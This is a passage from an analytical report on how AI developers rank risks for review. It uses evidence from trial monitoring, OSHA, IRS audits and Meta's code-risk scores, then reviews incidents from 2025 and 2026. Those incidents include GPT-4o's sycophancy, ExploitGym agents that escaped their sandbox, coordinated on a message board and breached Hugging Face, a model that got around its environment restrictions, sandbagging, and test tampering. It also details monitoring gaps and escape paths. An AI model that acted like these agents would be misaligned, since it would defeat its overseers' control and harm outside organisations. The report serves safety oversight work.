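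Giving automated auditors more information does not always help either. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 66.7% of known faults when given summaries of how agents had attempted the tests, up from 45.8% without them. It also reported slightly fewer problems in total (105 instead of 114), so people had less to read. But two other models exactly identified fewer of the faults when given the same summaries. A developer should therefore test each combination of model and material on known faults before relying on it, and preferably use more than one model.

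Ordinary staff and users also find failures that no auditor is looking for, since they use a system in ways that nobody planned. Vadlamani and colleagues list them alongside professional auditors for this reason. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are especially useful because they can reveal a risk before anyone is harmed. Suppose an unlisted failure causes harm once in every 20 occurrences. If staff report a tenth of the harmless occurrences, the developer has about a 66% chance of receiving a report before the first harm. If they report three-tenths, the chance is about 85%. A short form and a promise not to blame the person reporting might achieve that increase in reporting much more cheaply than extra auditors.

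Near-miss reports also reach the inventory without passing through the ranking, so they weaken the self-confirming loop. But they depend on somebody noticing that something nearly went wrong, and people may never notice a model that quietly distorts its own test results.

### How many hours to hold back

Open-ended search takes time away from listed risks. In the earlier example with four listed risks, the best split of 100 hours averted about 112 units of harm. If the team reserves 20 hours for open-ended search, the best split of the remaining 80 averts about 98 units, or 14 fewer. Reserving a fifth of the hours reduces the harm averted by less than a fifth, because the team gives up the hours that would have averted the least.

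Let U be the expected harm from unlisted risks and suppose open-ended search finds it at a rate of 0.02 per hour. The reserve pays for itself if

U × (1 − exp(−0.02 × 20)) > 14

The expression in brackets is about 0.33, so U has to exceed about 42 units. The four listed risks carry 210 units, so the reserve is worthwhile if unlisted risks make up more than about a sixth of all expected harm. The result depends heavily on how good the searchers are:

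| Detection rate of open-ended search, per hour | Unlisted harm at which a 20-hour reserve breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 77 |
| 0.02 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 22 |

In the capture-recapture example, an estimated five problems were missing for every 25 found. If the harm from unlisted risks is in the same proportion to the harm from the four listed ones, U is 42, almost exactly the break-even point. The Good-Turing estimate of 7% implies a U of only about 16, so new types would need to be nearly three times as harmful as known ones to justify the reserve. There is good reason to think they are, since unlisted risks have no safeguards of their own. Reviewers who think alike also underestimate how many risks are missing.

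If unlisted risks account for 30% of all harm, as in the recall example at the start, U is 90. The 20-hour reserve then averts about 30 units and gives up 14, and the best reserve would be about 38 hours.

These figures assume that someone fully fixes whatever the search finds. If the team has only a general response plan that removes half of the harm, the break-even point doubles to about 85 units. However, the calculation covers only one round of review. Once a risk is on the list, the team can give it a score, a safeguard and a response plan for every later model, so a discovery can keep averting harm long after the 20 hours are over.

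The largest unknown is the detection rate. Planted faults can again give a rough estimate, provided nobody has told the searchers what kind of fault to expect. If 20 hours of searching at a detection rate of 0.02 per hour turn up nothing, the expected unlisted harm falls by about a third, and the team can reserve less time for searching in the next round, unless a new model or training method has given the searchers something new to look for.

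## What other fields have measured

Testing a ranking requires examining low-ranked units as well as high-ranked ones, or comparing outcomes with and without a review. Researchers have done this in medicine, workplace safety, tax and software, where failures are common enough to count.

### Hospitals with warning signs

A large clinical trial can involve more than a hundred hospitals. Its organisers send monitors to check that patients gave proper consent, that staff followed the treatment rules and that the reported data match the medical records. To save money, some organisers send monitors mainly to hospitals whose data suggest a problem. In the TEMPER study, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*) tested this practice in three cancer trials.

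Each hospital scored points for warning signs such as late forms, unanswered questions about its data or departures from the trial's rules. Between 2013 and 2016, monitors visited 42 hospitals that the trial teams had chosen, usually for their high scores. They also visited 42 hospitals with low scores, which an algorithm had matched to the first group by number of patients and time in the trial. The researchers then counted the hospitals with at least one "major" or "critical" problem that the trial's central staff did not already know about. A critical problem could seriously harm patients' rights or safety or cast doubt on key data, and a major problem was one grade less serious.

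| New problems found in TEMPER | Hospitals with warning signs | Matched hospitals | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical problem | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| The same, leaving out re-consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
| The same, leaving out all consent problems | 69% | 45% | 24 (3 to 44) |
| Any critical problem | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

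The warning signs made little difference on the study's main measure (first row). Most of the problems involved consent, and most of those involved re-consent, where patients are asked to sign again because information about the treatment has changed. Before the first analysis, a review committee recommended a second calculation that left out the re-consent problems, because these mostly involved minor updates that a letter could have covered. The warning signs were clearly useful on that second measure.

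Even so, they would leave most of the hospitals with serious problems unvisited. If they picked 20 of a trial's 100 hospitals, monitors would find serious problems at 17 of them, but about 48 of the other 80 would have serious problems too. This estimate assumes that the matched hospitals were typical of those without a visit.

The trials were already using most of these warning signs, though nobody had first checked whether they predicted anything. Only three had even a modest link with what monitors found: slow answers to data queries, departures from the rules and a general feeling of concern. Recruiting many patients, a common reason for a visit, had no clear link, and neither did the ratings trial staff gave hospitals beforehand. The study was small, and the monitors knew which hospitals had warning signs, but its result should still worry any developer that chooses review targets using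 signs it has not tested.

### Cutting the monitoring by half

The German-led ADAMON study tested whether monitors could do less without letting more violations through. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data against the medical records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they concentrated on key data, checked a sample of patients and returned more often to sites with noticeable problems. Independent auditors, who did not know which method each site had received, later examined the files of 1,618 patients.

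Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site, but the share of patients with a major violation was almost the same under both methods after adjustment for differences between trials and sites. The data rule out a reduction of more than about eight percentage points from extensive monitoring.

This is good evidence that the extra hours achieved little, but weaker evidence that the remaining hours were spent on the right things. Auditors found major violations in 62% of patients overall, and there was no sign that either method prevented them, since violations were no less common among later patients at a site than among earlier ones. Monitors did correct many consent problems afterwards. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on needlessly complicated trial rules, which more checking would not simplify.

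Hospitals must report serious adverse events, such as a patient's unexpected admission to intensive care. Of the events they reported late or not at all, 31% were never reported under risk-adapted monitoring, compared with 18% under extensive monitoring. The overall rate hides this worrying difference. The figures are raw and come from a small part of the data, but they concern the kind of omission that matters most for patients' safety. The study also left out the trials with the highest risk, because the two methods hardly differ for those. It therefore supports lighter review of low and medium risks but provides little evidence about the most dangerous work.

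Reviewers may find fewer faults in work rated high-risk. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) looked back at 43 studies monitored under the same framework and reported fewer findings in those rated high-risk than in the others. The likely reason is that people plan a dangerous study more carefully and regulators watch it more closely. Moving monitors to wherever they found the most faults would take them away from the studies in which a fault could do the most harm.

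### Inspections chosen by lottery

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for hazards. If injuries fall after OSHA inspects a factory that had a bad year, the inspection may have reduced them, or the bad year may have been bad luck. One OSHA programme avoided this problem by allocating some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that programme to measure the effect of an inspection.

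On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%, which implies that a typical workplace in the study would otherwise have had about 27. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces would have benefited most. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors to those workplaces.

The earlier division of 100 hours of review depended on the difference between the size of a risk and the harm that review would avert. That difference mattered little in the OSHA data, where ranking workplaces by expected injuries would have averted nearly as many injuries as ranking them by the number of injuries an inspection was expected to avert. This is encouraging for a safety team that can estimate the size of its risks but not how much a reviewer would reduce them.

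The gain from better targeting is an estimate from past data, and OSHA has not tested the new ranking in actual inspections. The gain also depends on employers recording injuries honestly. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, targeting by injury rate alone misses firms that under-report injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions, such as an unguarded machine, have not yet hurt anyone badly.

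### Random audits and the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and selects others at random. Audits of suspicious returns bring in more money on average, but the IRS needs random audits to estimate the tax gap, the total amount of tax that people fail to pay, because people whose returns look suspicious probably hide more than most. Random audits also show what is in the returns that the IRS's current methods would not flag, which limits the problem of selective labels.

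*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a single rule for choosing which tax returns to audit each year. The chosen returns have to bring in a lot of money and also give an accurate, ideally unbiased, estimate for all taxpayers. On real IRS data, the method brought in about as much as the methods it was compared with, while keeping the estimate unbiased. The IRS was using the results to improve how it selects returns.

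It is possible to have both because a sample does not need to give every return an equal chance, as long as every return has some chance and the auditors know what it is. The standard correction gives each result a weight:

estimated total = sum of (tax found in each audited return ÷ that return's chance of an audit)

Suppose a tax agency receives 1,000 returns. The 100 that look suspicious each understate the tax owed by $5,000, and the other 900 each understate it by $500. The true tax gap is $950,000, and the agency can afford 100 audits.

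| Suspicious returns audited | Other returns audited | Tax recovered | Weight of each other return | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $500,000 | None | Nothing about the other 900 |
| 95 | 5 | $477,500 | 180 | A very unstable estimate of the gap |
| 80 | 20 | $410,000 | 45 | A steadier estimate of the gap |

Auditing five ordinary returns loses less than 5% of the revenue, but if one of them had $10,000 hidden in it, that return would add $1.8 million to the estimate. With 20 ordinary returns, it would still add $450,000. A safety team could use the same method by giving every unit in its inventory a known chance of review that rises with its risk score. The team would keep most of the benefit of ranking and could also estimate how many failures the ranking misses. Like the other corrections for selective labels, this method covers only units in the inventory.

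### Predicting which code changes will fail

Software companies have the best data, because they make thousands of changes a day and soon discover when one breaks something. In 2013, Kamei and colleagues studied 11 open-source and commercial projects and showed that using a statistical model to choose which changes to inspect could catch 35% of those that introduced defects, with 20% of the effort of inspecting everything. Inspecting changes at random with the same effort would catch about 20% on average.

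Meta has since built a score that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident affecting users. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained several versions on past changes and tested them on 181,052 later ones, of which 305 had caused such an incident. The simplest version used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched and whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident. The best version was a language model that Meta had trained on its own code changes and then on changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident.

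| Changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents captured by the simple model | Incidents captured by the best language model | Flagged changes per captured incident, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The riskiest 5% of changes contain about five times their share of the incidents. But almost three-quarters of the incidents come from the other 95%, and a reviewer who spent half an hour on each flagged change would need more than 56 hours to reach one that will cause an incident. The study measured only whether the score would have flagged the change, not whether a reviewer would have found the fault.

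The score also worked in another part of the company, where it captured 39.4% of 160 incidents by flagging 10% of changes. Its accuracy depended heavily on training with records of past incidents. Without that final training, the same language model captured only 12.1% of incidents in the 5% of changes it rated riskiest, fewer than the simple model captured using a few basic facts.

Meta (2025) reported that the score allowed engineers to make more than 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024, when the company would previously have blocked them. It described the result as "minimal production impact" but did not give the number of incidents. It also said that changes to configuration, the settings that control how software runs, are another large source of incidents. The original score covered only code, so it could not flag these changes, and Meta has begun to build separate models for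 them.

### Using a prediction to change the review

In 2013 Lewis and colleagues reported that Google had deployed an algorithm that flagged code likely to contain bugs. They found no identifiable change in how Google's developers behaved.

For the riskiest 5% of code changes, Meta automatically assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience, and anyone who tried to go ahead without that person's approval had to give a reason. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, tested this in a randomised trial of 15,794 changes over five weeks. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, developers abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up scoring below the high-risk threshold. The time from proposal to completion rose by less than half a percent.

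These results show that the new procedure changed behaviour, which the Google predictions had not, but they don't show that it prevented incidents. A lower final score is only weak evidence that it did, because the model that flagged the change also calculates the score, and authors may have learned what lowers it.

The trial was also too small to settle whether extra review of the riskiest changes makes them safer. If the riskiest 5% caused incidents at the rate in the earlier test, about 70 changes in each half of the trial would cause an incident. If extra review prevented a tenth of those incidents, the two halves would differ by about seven, but chance alone would often produce a difference of 12. Even Meta, with its enormous number of changes, would need a much longer trial to detect the effect.

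Meta also uses the risk score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system the company built after the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year. RADAR combines the score with fixed rules and an AI reviewer, and sends anything doubtful to a person. It has reviewed about 535,000 changes. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

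Much of the difference behind the one-in-fifty figure comes from selection, so the figure is weaker evidence for automated review than it seems. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, before RADAR existed, the safer half of all changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. RADAR adds further filters, so its changes should be safer still whether or not its AI reviewer catches anything. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Their figures do support the claim that a ranking can be reliable at the low-risk end, which a developer needs if it wants to withdraw people from routine work.

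Some of RADAR's rules reflect caution about that ranking. Meta's automated coding tool works from standard sets of instructions, one for each kind of task. A set qualifies for approval without human review only once it has enough completed changes and has had no production incidents in the past 60 days. Meta also excludes sets with words such as "test" in their names, so that a person still reviews automated changes to tests. An AI developer whose models might tamper with their own tests has even more reason to adopt that rule.

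### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

These fields could improve their rankings, or at least show that the rankings were useful, because they had many failures to learn from, recorded them, changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain true, and checked some cases that the rankings would have skipped. AI developers meet these conditions to very different degrees.

The first condition concerns the total number of failures rather than their rate per unit. Severe incidents followed only about one in 600 of the Meta changes in the test, but Meta had 1,981 such incidents to train its models on. In TEMPER, 81% of the hospitals without warning signs had serious problems, so even a perfect warning sign would have raised a monitor's success rate by less than a quarter. Targeting helps most when failures are rare in any one unit but numerous in total, which requires a very large number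 of similar units.

AI companies have that for code changes and agent transcripts, but not for large training runs or release decisions. As far as the public record shows, any one company has had few severe failures. If a developer had ten, and six came from the top tenth of its ranking, the ranking would look excellent, but the true share of severe failures in that tenth could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Meta's best model captured 42.3% at the same cutoff, with a corresponding range of about 37% to 48%.

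Outcomes are also difficult to record because some AI failures may go unnoticed. A website outage is easy to notice, and at Meta experts then trace each severe incident to its cause. But a model that quietly weakens the training of its successor may produce no visible event. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal, even though this was an ordinary intrusion that left logs. A ranking trained on such records would reflect which failures are easy to notice, much as OSHA's injury figures make firms that don't report injuries look safer.

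A stable process is probably the hardest condition to meet. Researchers have repeatedly found that defect-prediction models become less accurate as software changes, and *IRJIT* (2022) summarises earlier work in which they typically lost predictive power after a year. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) measured the decline in OpenStack, a large open-source project, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen faulty change above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The models lost eight to 19 percentage points within 12 months, so a model that started at 75% could end the year at 56%, barely better than guessing.

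The usual remedy is to retrain on recent failures, and how well that works depends on how quickly they accumulate. Meta's 305 test incidents occurred over about three months, slightly less than the roughly 110 days between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. A company with Meta's rate of incidents could therefore retrain its ranking for each new model. A company with only three severe failures in that time would have to rely on failures of older models, whose abilities and behaviour may differ.

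This problem is smaller for access controls, logging and the software that runs experiments, which change more gradually than the models do and have frequent minor failures. A developer could reasonably train a risk score on changes to these systems, as Meta has done, but should trust such a score much less for a new training method, where past failures may be irrelevant.

Random checks are the one condition that any developer can choose to meet. OSHA's lottery, the IRS's random audits and TEMPER's visits to apparently trouble-free hospitals all covered cases that a strict ranking would have skipped. In all three, the information justified some loss of efficiency. OpenAI's random sample of activity that its classifiers do not flag serves the same purpose for transcripts, but reviewing some low-ranked training environments and safeguards would take a separate decision.

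### Learning from near misses

A developer may not have to wait for disasters to collect data. Its agents already ignore instructions, tamper with tests and try to make forbidden connections, and monitors can record thousands of these small failures. If small failures have the same causes as large ones, the developer can collect all the data it needs within the life of a single model.

The medical studies show that a large total of minor failures can be dominated by a kind that has little to do with serious harm. In TEMPER, the many re-consent problems nearly hid the fact that the warning signs helped with other serious problems. In ADAMON, the overall rate of violations was similar under both methods, although more serious adverse events went entirely unreported under one of them. In the 43 studies that von Niederhäusern and colleagues examined, counting findings would have ranked the high-risk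 studies last.

A near miss is more informative when it lies on a known path to the severe failure. The developer can then estimate the danger in two parts:

expected severe failures = near misses × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

For instance, agents might escape their closed test environment 50 times a year, with a second barrier stopping them from reaching any outside system. The developer can count the escapes and test the barrier by attacking it. If two of 100 attacks succeed, the best estimate is one severe failure a year, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 3.5. This estimate is imprecise, but the developer can get it without waiting for a disaster, and it is good enough to rank this path above an equally harmful one that is a hundred times less likely.

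The calculation assumes that the barrier would stop a real escape as often as it stops a test attack. That assumption could be badly wrong if the agents that escape are the most capable, since whatever let them through the first barrier may help them through the second. A developer can reduce this error by repeating the test attacks with its strongest model, starting from the point that escaping agents reached.

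Some dangerous failures leave no near misses to count. With sandbagging, a developer would record only the clumsy attempts, and more such data would only help it recognise clumsy models. For these failures, the developer has to rely on planted examples, such as a model trained to underperform in secret.

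## What the AI failures of 2025 and 2026 show

AI developers have published accounts of too few severe failures for anyone to measure how well their rankings work, but some accounts are detailed enough to follow a single risk through the process. Five questions apply to each case: did the developer list the risk, did it rank the risk high, did anyone review the stage at which the risk appeared, was there a sign of trouble, and did anyone act on that sign? Each "no" corresponds to one of the five ways to fail described earlier.

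### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an account of the mistake at the start of May.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked experienced testers to try the model by hand, and gave the update to a small share of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the old version. The evaluations and the user trial gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not identify sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI launched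 the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had ranked it too low to test for it or let it block a launch. Managers were therefore weighing favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. The user trial was also poor evidence about sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery and a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers look good.

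### Seven weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Agents based mainly on an unreleased research model left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

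OpenAI had several earlier signs. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the incident, published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
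| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation that day and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

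Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data were safe.

The alert of 27 June is the most revealing of these signs, because the responders had already made the difficult diagnosis. They had traced the activity to the right evaluation and knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, but they let the run continue. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, they would probably have had to stop it.

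OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, but it treated the incident as an ordinary security breach. It closed the routes that the agents had used but did not ask why so many agents had been looking for a route. By 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were on the internet again.

The training records also contained warning signs. OpenAI reread them after the attack and found that models had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some had earned rewards for it, so training had strengthened the habit. Agents had also begun to share more information that they were not supposed to.

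Another sign took no security expertise to find. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anyone who reviewed the past results before July could have seen that OpenAI was giving very persistent agents many tasks with no known solution.

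OpenAI had already seen this problem in the long-task model described earlier. It reports that in one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment and published them on a public website. OpenAI built a monitor that could pause such a model mid-session, and restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. The company therefore probably knew before the attack that a persistent model might leave its test environment, but the agents in the ExploitGym runs had no comparable monitor. The Stack also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident of this kind.

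### What OpenAI's lists said about the risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which was still in force at the time, listed "undermining safeguards" as a research category, defined as a model's ability and tendency to act against the safeguards placed on it. If a model had High or Critical capabilities in a tracked category, the framework required the case for its safeguards to remain sound given any such behaviour that OpenAI had discovered. But "undermining safeguards" had no capability threshold of its own.

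The framework's entry on cybersecurity, a tracked category, warns that models able to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a test environment) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. Yet for models with High cyber capability, the entry requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it does not make clear whether a large evaluation counts.

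OpenAI's second framework, its May 2026 document for regulators, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. This includes a model evading its developer's controls, but OpenAI calls most of the associated risk tiers exploratory. The framework covers models released to customers, but internal models only "in some cases". Its incident response plan relies on sources including automated monitoring and concerns raised by staff, both of which had produced a warning by the end of June.

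The engineers who designed the test environment had also listed this risk. According to the technical report, their controls were intended to prevent uncontrolled connections to the outside, among other risks. The failure was therefore on at least three lists, so the attack cannot be blamed on a danger that nobody had thought of.

In July, OpenAI's framework listed the general risk of undermining safeguards but seems to have left out one of its most important mechanisms. It describes a model colluding with the models that oversee it, but not agents on separate tasks finding one another and working together. This cooperation mattered because, as Wijk and colleagues found, the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger for escalation.

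### The missing safeguards and the replay

The models that OpenAI's customers used in July had safeguards that the ExploitGym agents lacked: classifiers that blocked dangerous cyber requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that could review risky actions before they took place. In later experiments, OpenAI added the standing instructions and the software that surrounds its models in normal use. In some cases, this reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

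Leaving out some of these protections made sense, because a classifier that blocks hacking would make a capable model look harmless in the test. Monitoring does not have this problem, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not change the test score. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on ExploitGym.

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of what those monitors did cover. Its announcement of 18 August said that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. The technical report, published eight days later, says that the focus was on internal coding and not on research workloads. The difference matters because the agents' bad habits grew during training. If the monitors covered those training runs, either they failed to detect the habits or nobody acted on the alerts. If the monitors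 did not cover those runs, OpenAI had a gap in coverage there as well as in the evaluations.

In the replay described earlier, OpenAI's expanded monitoring alerted staff more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result benefits from hindsight, and a replay tests only detection, not whether staff would act on the alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood it fairly well and let the run continue. If staff stopped runs after only a third of such alerts, even a perfect monitor would prevent only a third of such attacks.

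A small random sample of transcripts might also have exposed the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 30,000, about 4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 74 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 90,000 agents, the same chance would have required about 224 transcripts. The signs in the transcripts were easy to notice, since agents that found the board often reasoned about it with great excitement.

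But the timing of the sample would have mattered. Only a little over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and finding one of those 50 among 30,000 with the same confidence would have required reading about 1,800 transcripts. The transcripts were also extremely long, so readers would have needed AI tools to find the relevant passages. Sampling would probably have missed the first messages, but it would have been fairly likely to reveal the board by the time hundreds of agents were using it.

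### When the test is the hazard

Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

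AISI's cyber test, mentioned earlier, went wrong in a similar way. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. The agents had internet access but no explicit rules for using it, which AISI names as a possible cause. One action relied on a credential that another laboratory's agent had left publicly exposed. A list that covers each model separately would be unlikely to include that combination.

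The public record does not make clear whether Anthropic, Meta or AISI had listed a badly configured test as a risk. OpenAI's framework may show why developers might not. It treats evaluations mainly as a way to find out whether a model is dangerous, so its safeguards apply to the internal deployments and releases that follow. A reviewer working from such a document would ask whether the test gives an accurate result, but might never ask what the model could do to other people during the test.

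Four organisations had the same kind of failure within a few months, so it is more likely that they overlooked the same risk than that they made four unrelated mistakes. Developers read one another's frameworks and borrow from the same published lists, so agreement between their risk inventories is weak evidence that the inventories are complete. An entry for this risk would have taken little effort to write. Before a test starts, a reviewer could check what the agents can connect to, what instructions they have about those connections, whether the tasks have solutions, whether monitors are running and who may stop the run.

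### Risks that OpenAI caught

Some risks on OpenAI's list did receive attention in time, most clearly Astra's cyber capability. Cybersecurity was a tracked category with its own tests and thresholds, and on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The company then tightened monitoring and security for the model and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

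This response came close to what the framework requires, which is a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls, and the August announcement does not make clear whether those controls met that standard.

The finding may also have come late. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported after the Hugging Face attack that AI safety experts thought the attack showed a Critical capability. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. The agents in July broke into what OpenAI calls "hardened production environments" without anyone giving them that goal. OpenAI presents the evidence about Astra as separate from the incident, but the models behind the attack seem to have met much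 of the definition weeks before the company applied it to Astra.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The problem was different from GPT-4o's, and this time OpenAI had tested for the behaviour directly, whereas the GPT-4o launch went ahead without such a test. OpenAI also accepted the commercial cost of acting on the result. However, shelving a release protects only customers, and a model that exceeds its authority can already do harm inside the company that tests it.

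In the breach of 20 September, the expanded monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, as Business Today reports, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This was much faster than in the Hugging Face case, where nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign and the decision to stop the evaluation. However, OpenAI had spent much of August searching its research environments for weaknesses and had missed the one behind the September breach.

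### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the risk listed? | How did it rank? | Was the stage reviewed? | Was there a sign? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Discussed, but with no release test | Too low to block a launch | Yes | Testers felt that something was off | Only after release |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, except for cooperation between agents | Evaluations ranked below other work | Partly, without monitoring of reasoning | Yes, from late May | Partly on 5 July, fully from 19 July |
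| Breaches at Anthropic and Meta | Not public | Not public | Anthropic's tests were misconfigured | Not public | Both companies disclosed them later |
| AISI's cyber test | Not public | Not public | Instructions left out the rules on internet use | Not public | AISI paused its riskiest tests |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks | Not the specific failures | Not ranked | Yes, in limited internal use | Staff saw unwanted actions | OpenAI paused access |
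| Astra's cyber capability | Yes | Among the top risks | Yes, during development | Evidence of a possible Critical level | OpenAI restricted or paused the work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | High enough to block a launch | Yes, before release | Internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release |
| September alert | Yes | Among the top risks | Yes, during training | Alert within 15 minutes | Yes, after a delay |

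### How far to trust these accounts

Nobody can work out a success rate from this table, because companies do not publish a representative sample of their failures. Hugging Face had announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the public would have heard about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. A company may not disclose a failure that harms nobody outside it, but it has good reason to publicise the problems it catches. The law may not require disclosure either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover the internal model that did most of the damage in the July attack. Developers also sometimes take weeks to learn of a failure, as happened with the Australian portal breach.

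Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. The only independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack cited here, by Wijk and colleagues, was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the missed warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response to the attack. OpenAI is the only source on who knew what before the attack. It could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

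OpenAI stresses that the agents attacked because they were trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Both agree that many agents already had the correct answers and wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. The agents' motive affects what a developer should add to its list. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them, but reviewing the tasks and what the agents believed about the scoring might have helped.

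Early accounts can also be wrong about the basic timeline. The Decoder first reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. A month after the attack became public, OpenAI's report dated the first observed problematic behaviour to late May, which makes the gap nearly eight weeks. The accounts of other cases in the table are much shorter and could change just as much.

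Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled in June, and a team that stopped an evaluation after each of several hundred harmless alerts would get little work done. This is a fair defence of the team that noticed something odd in late May, but it is much weaker for 27 June, when responders had already established that the activity was real and came from agents doing something nobody had intended.

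### Whether the ranking or the follow-up failed

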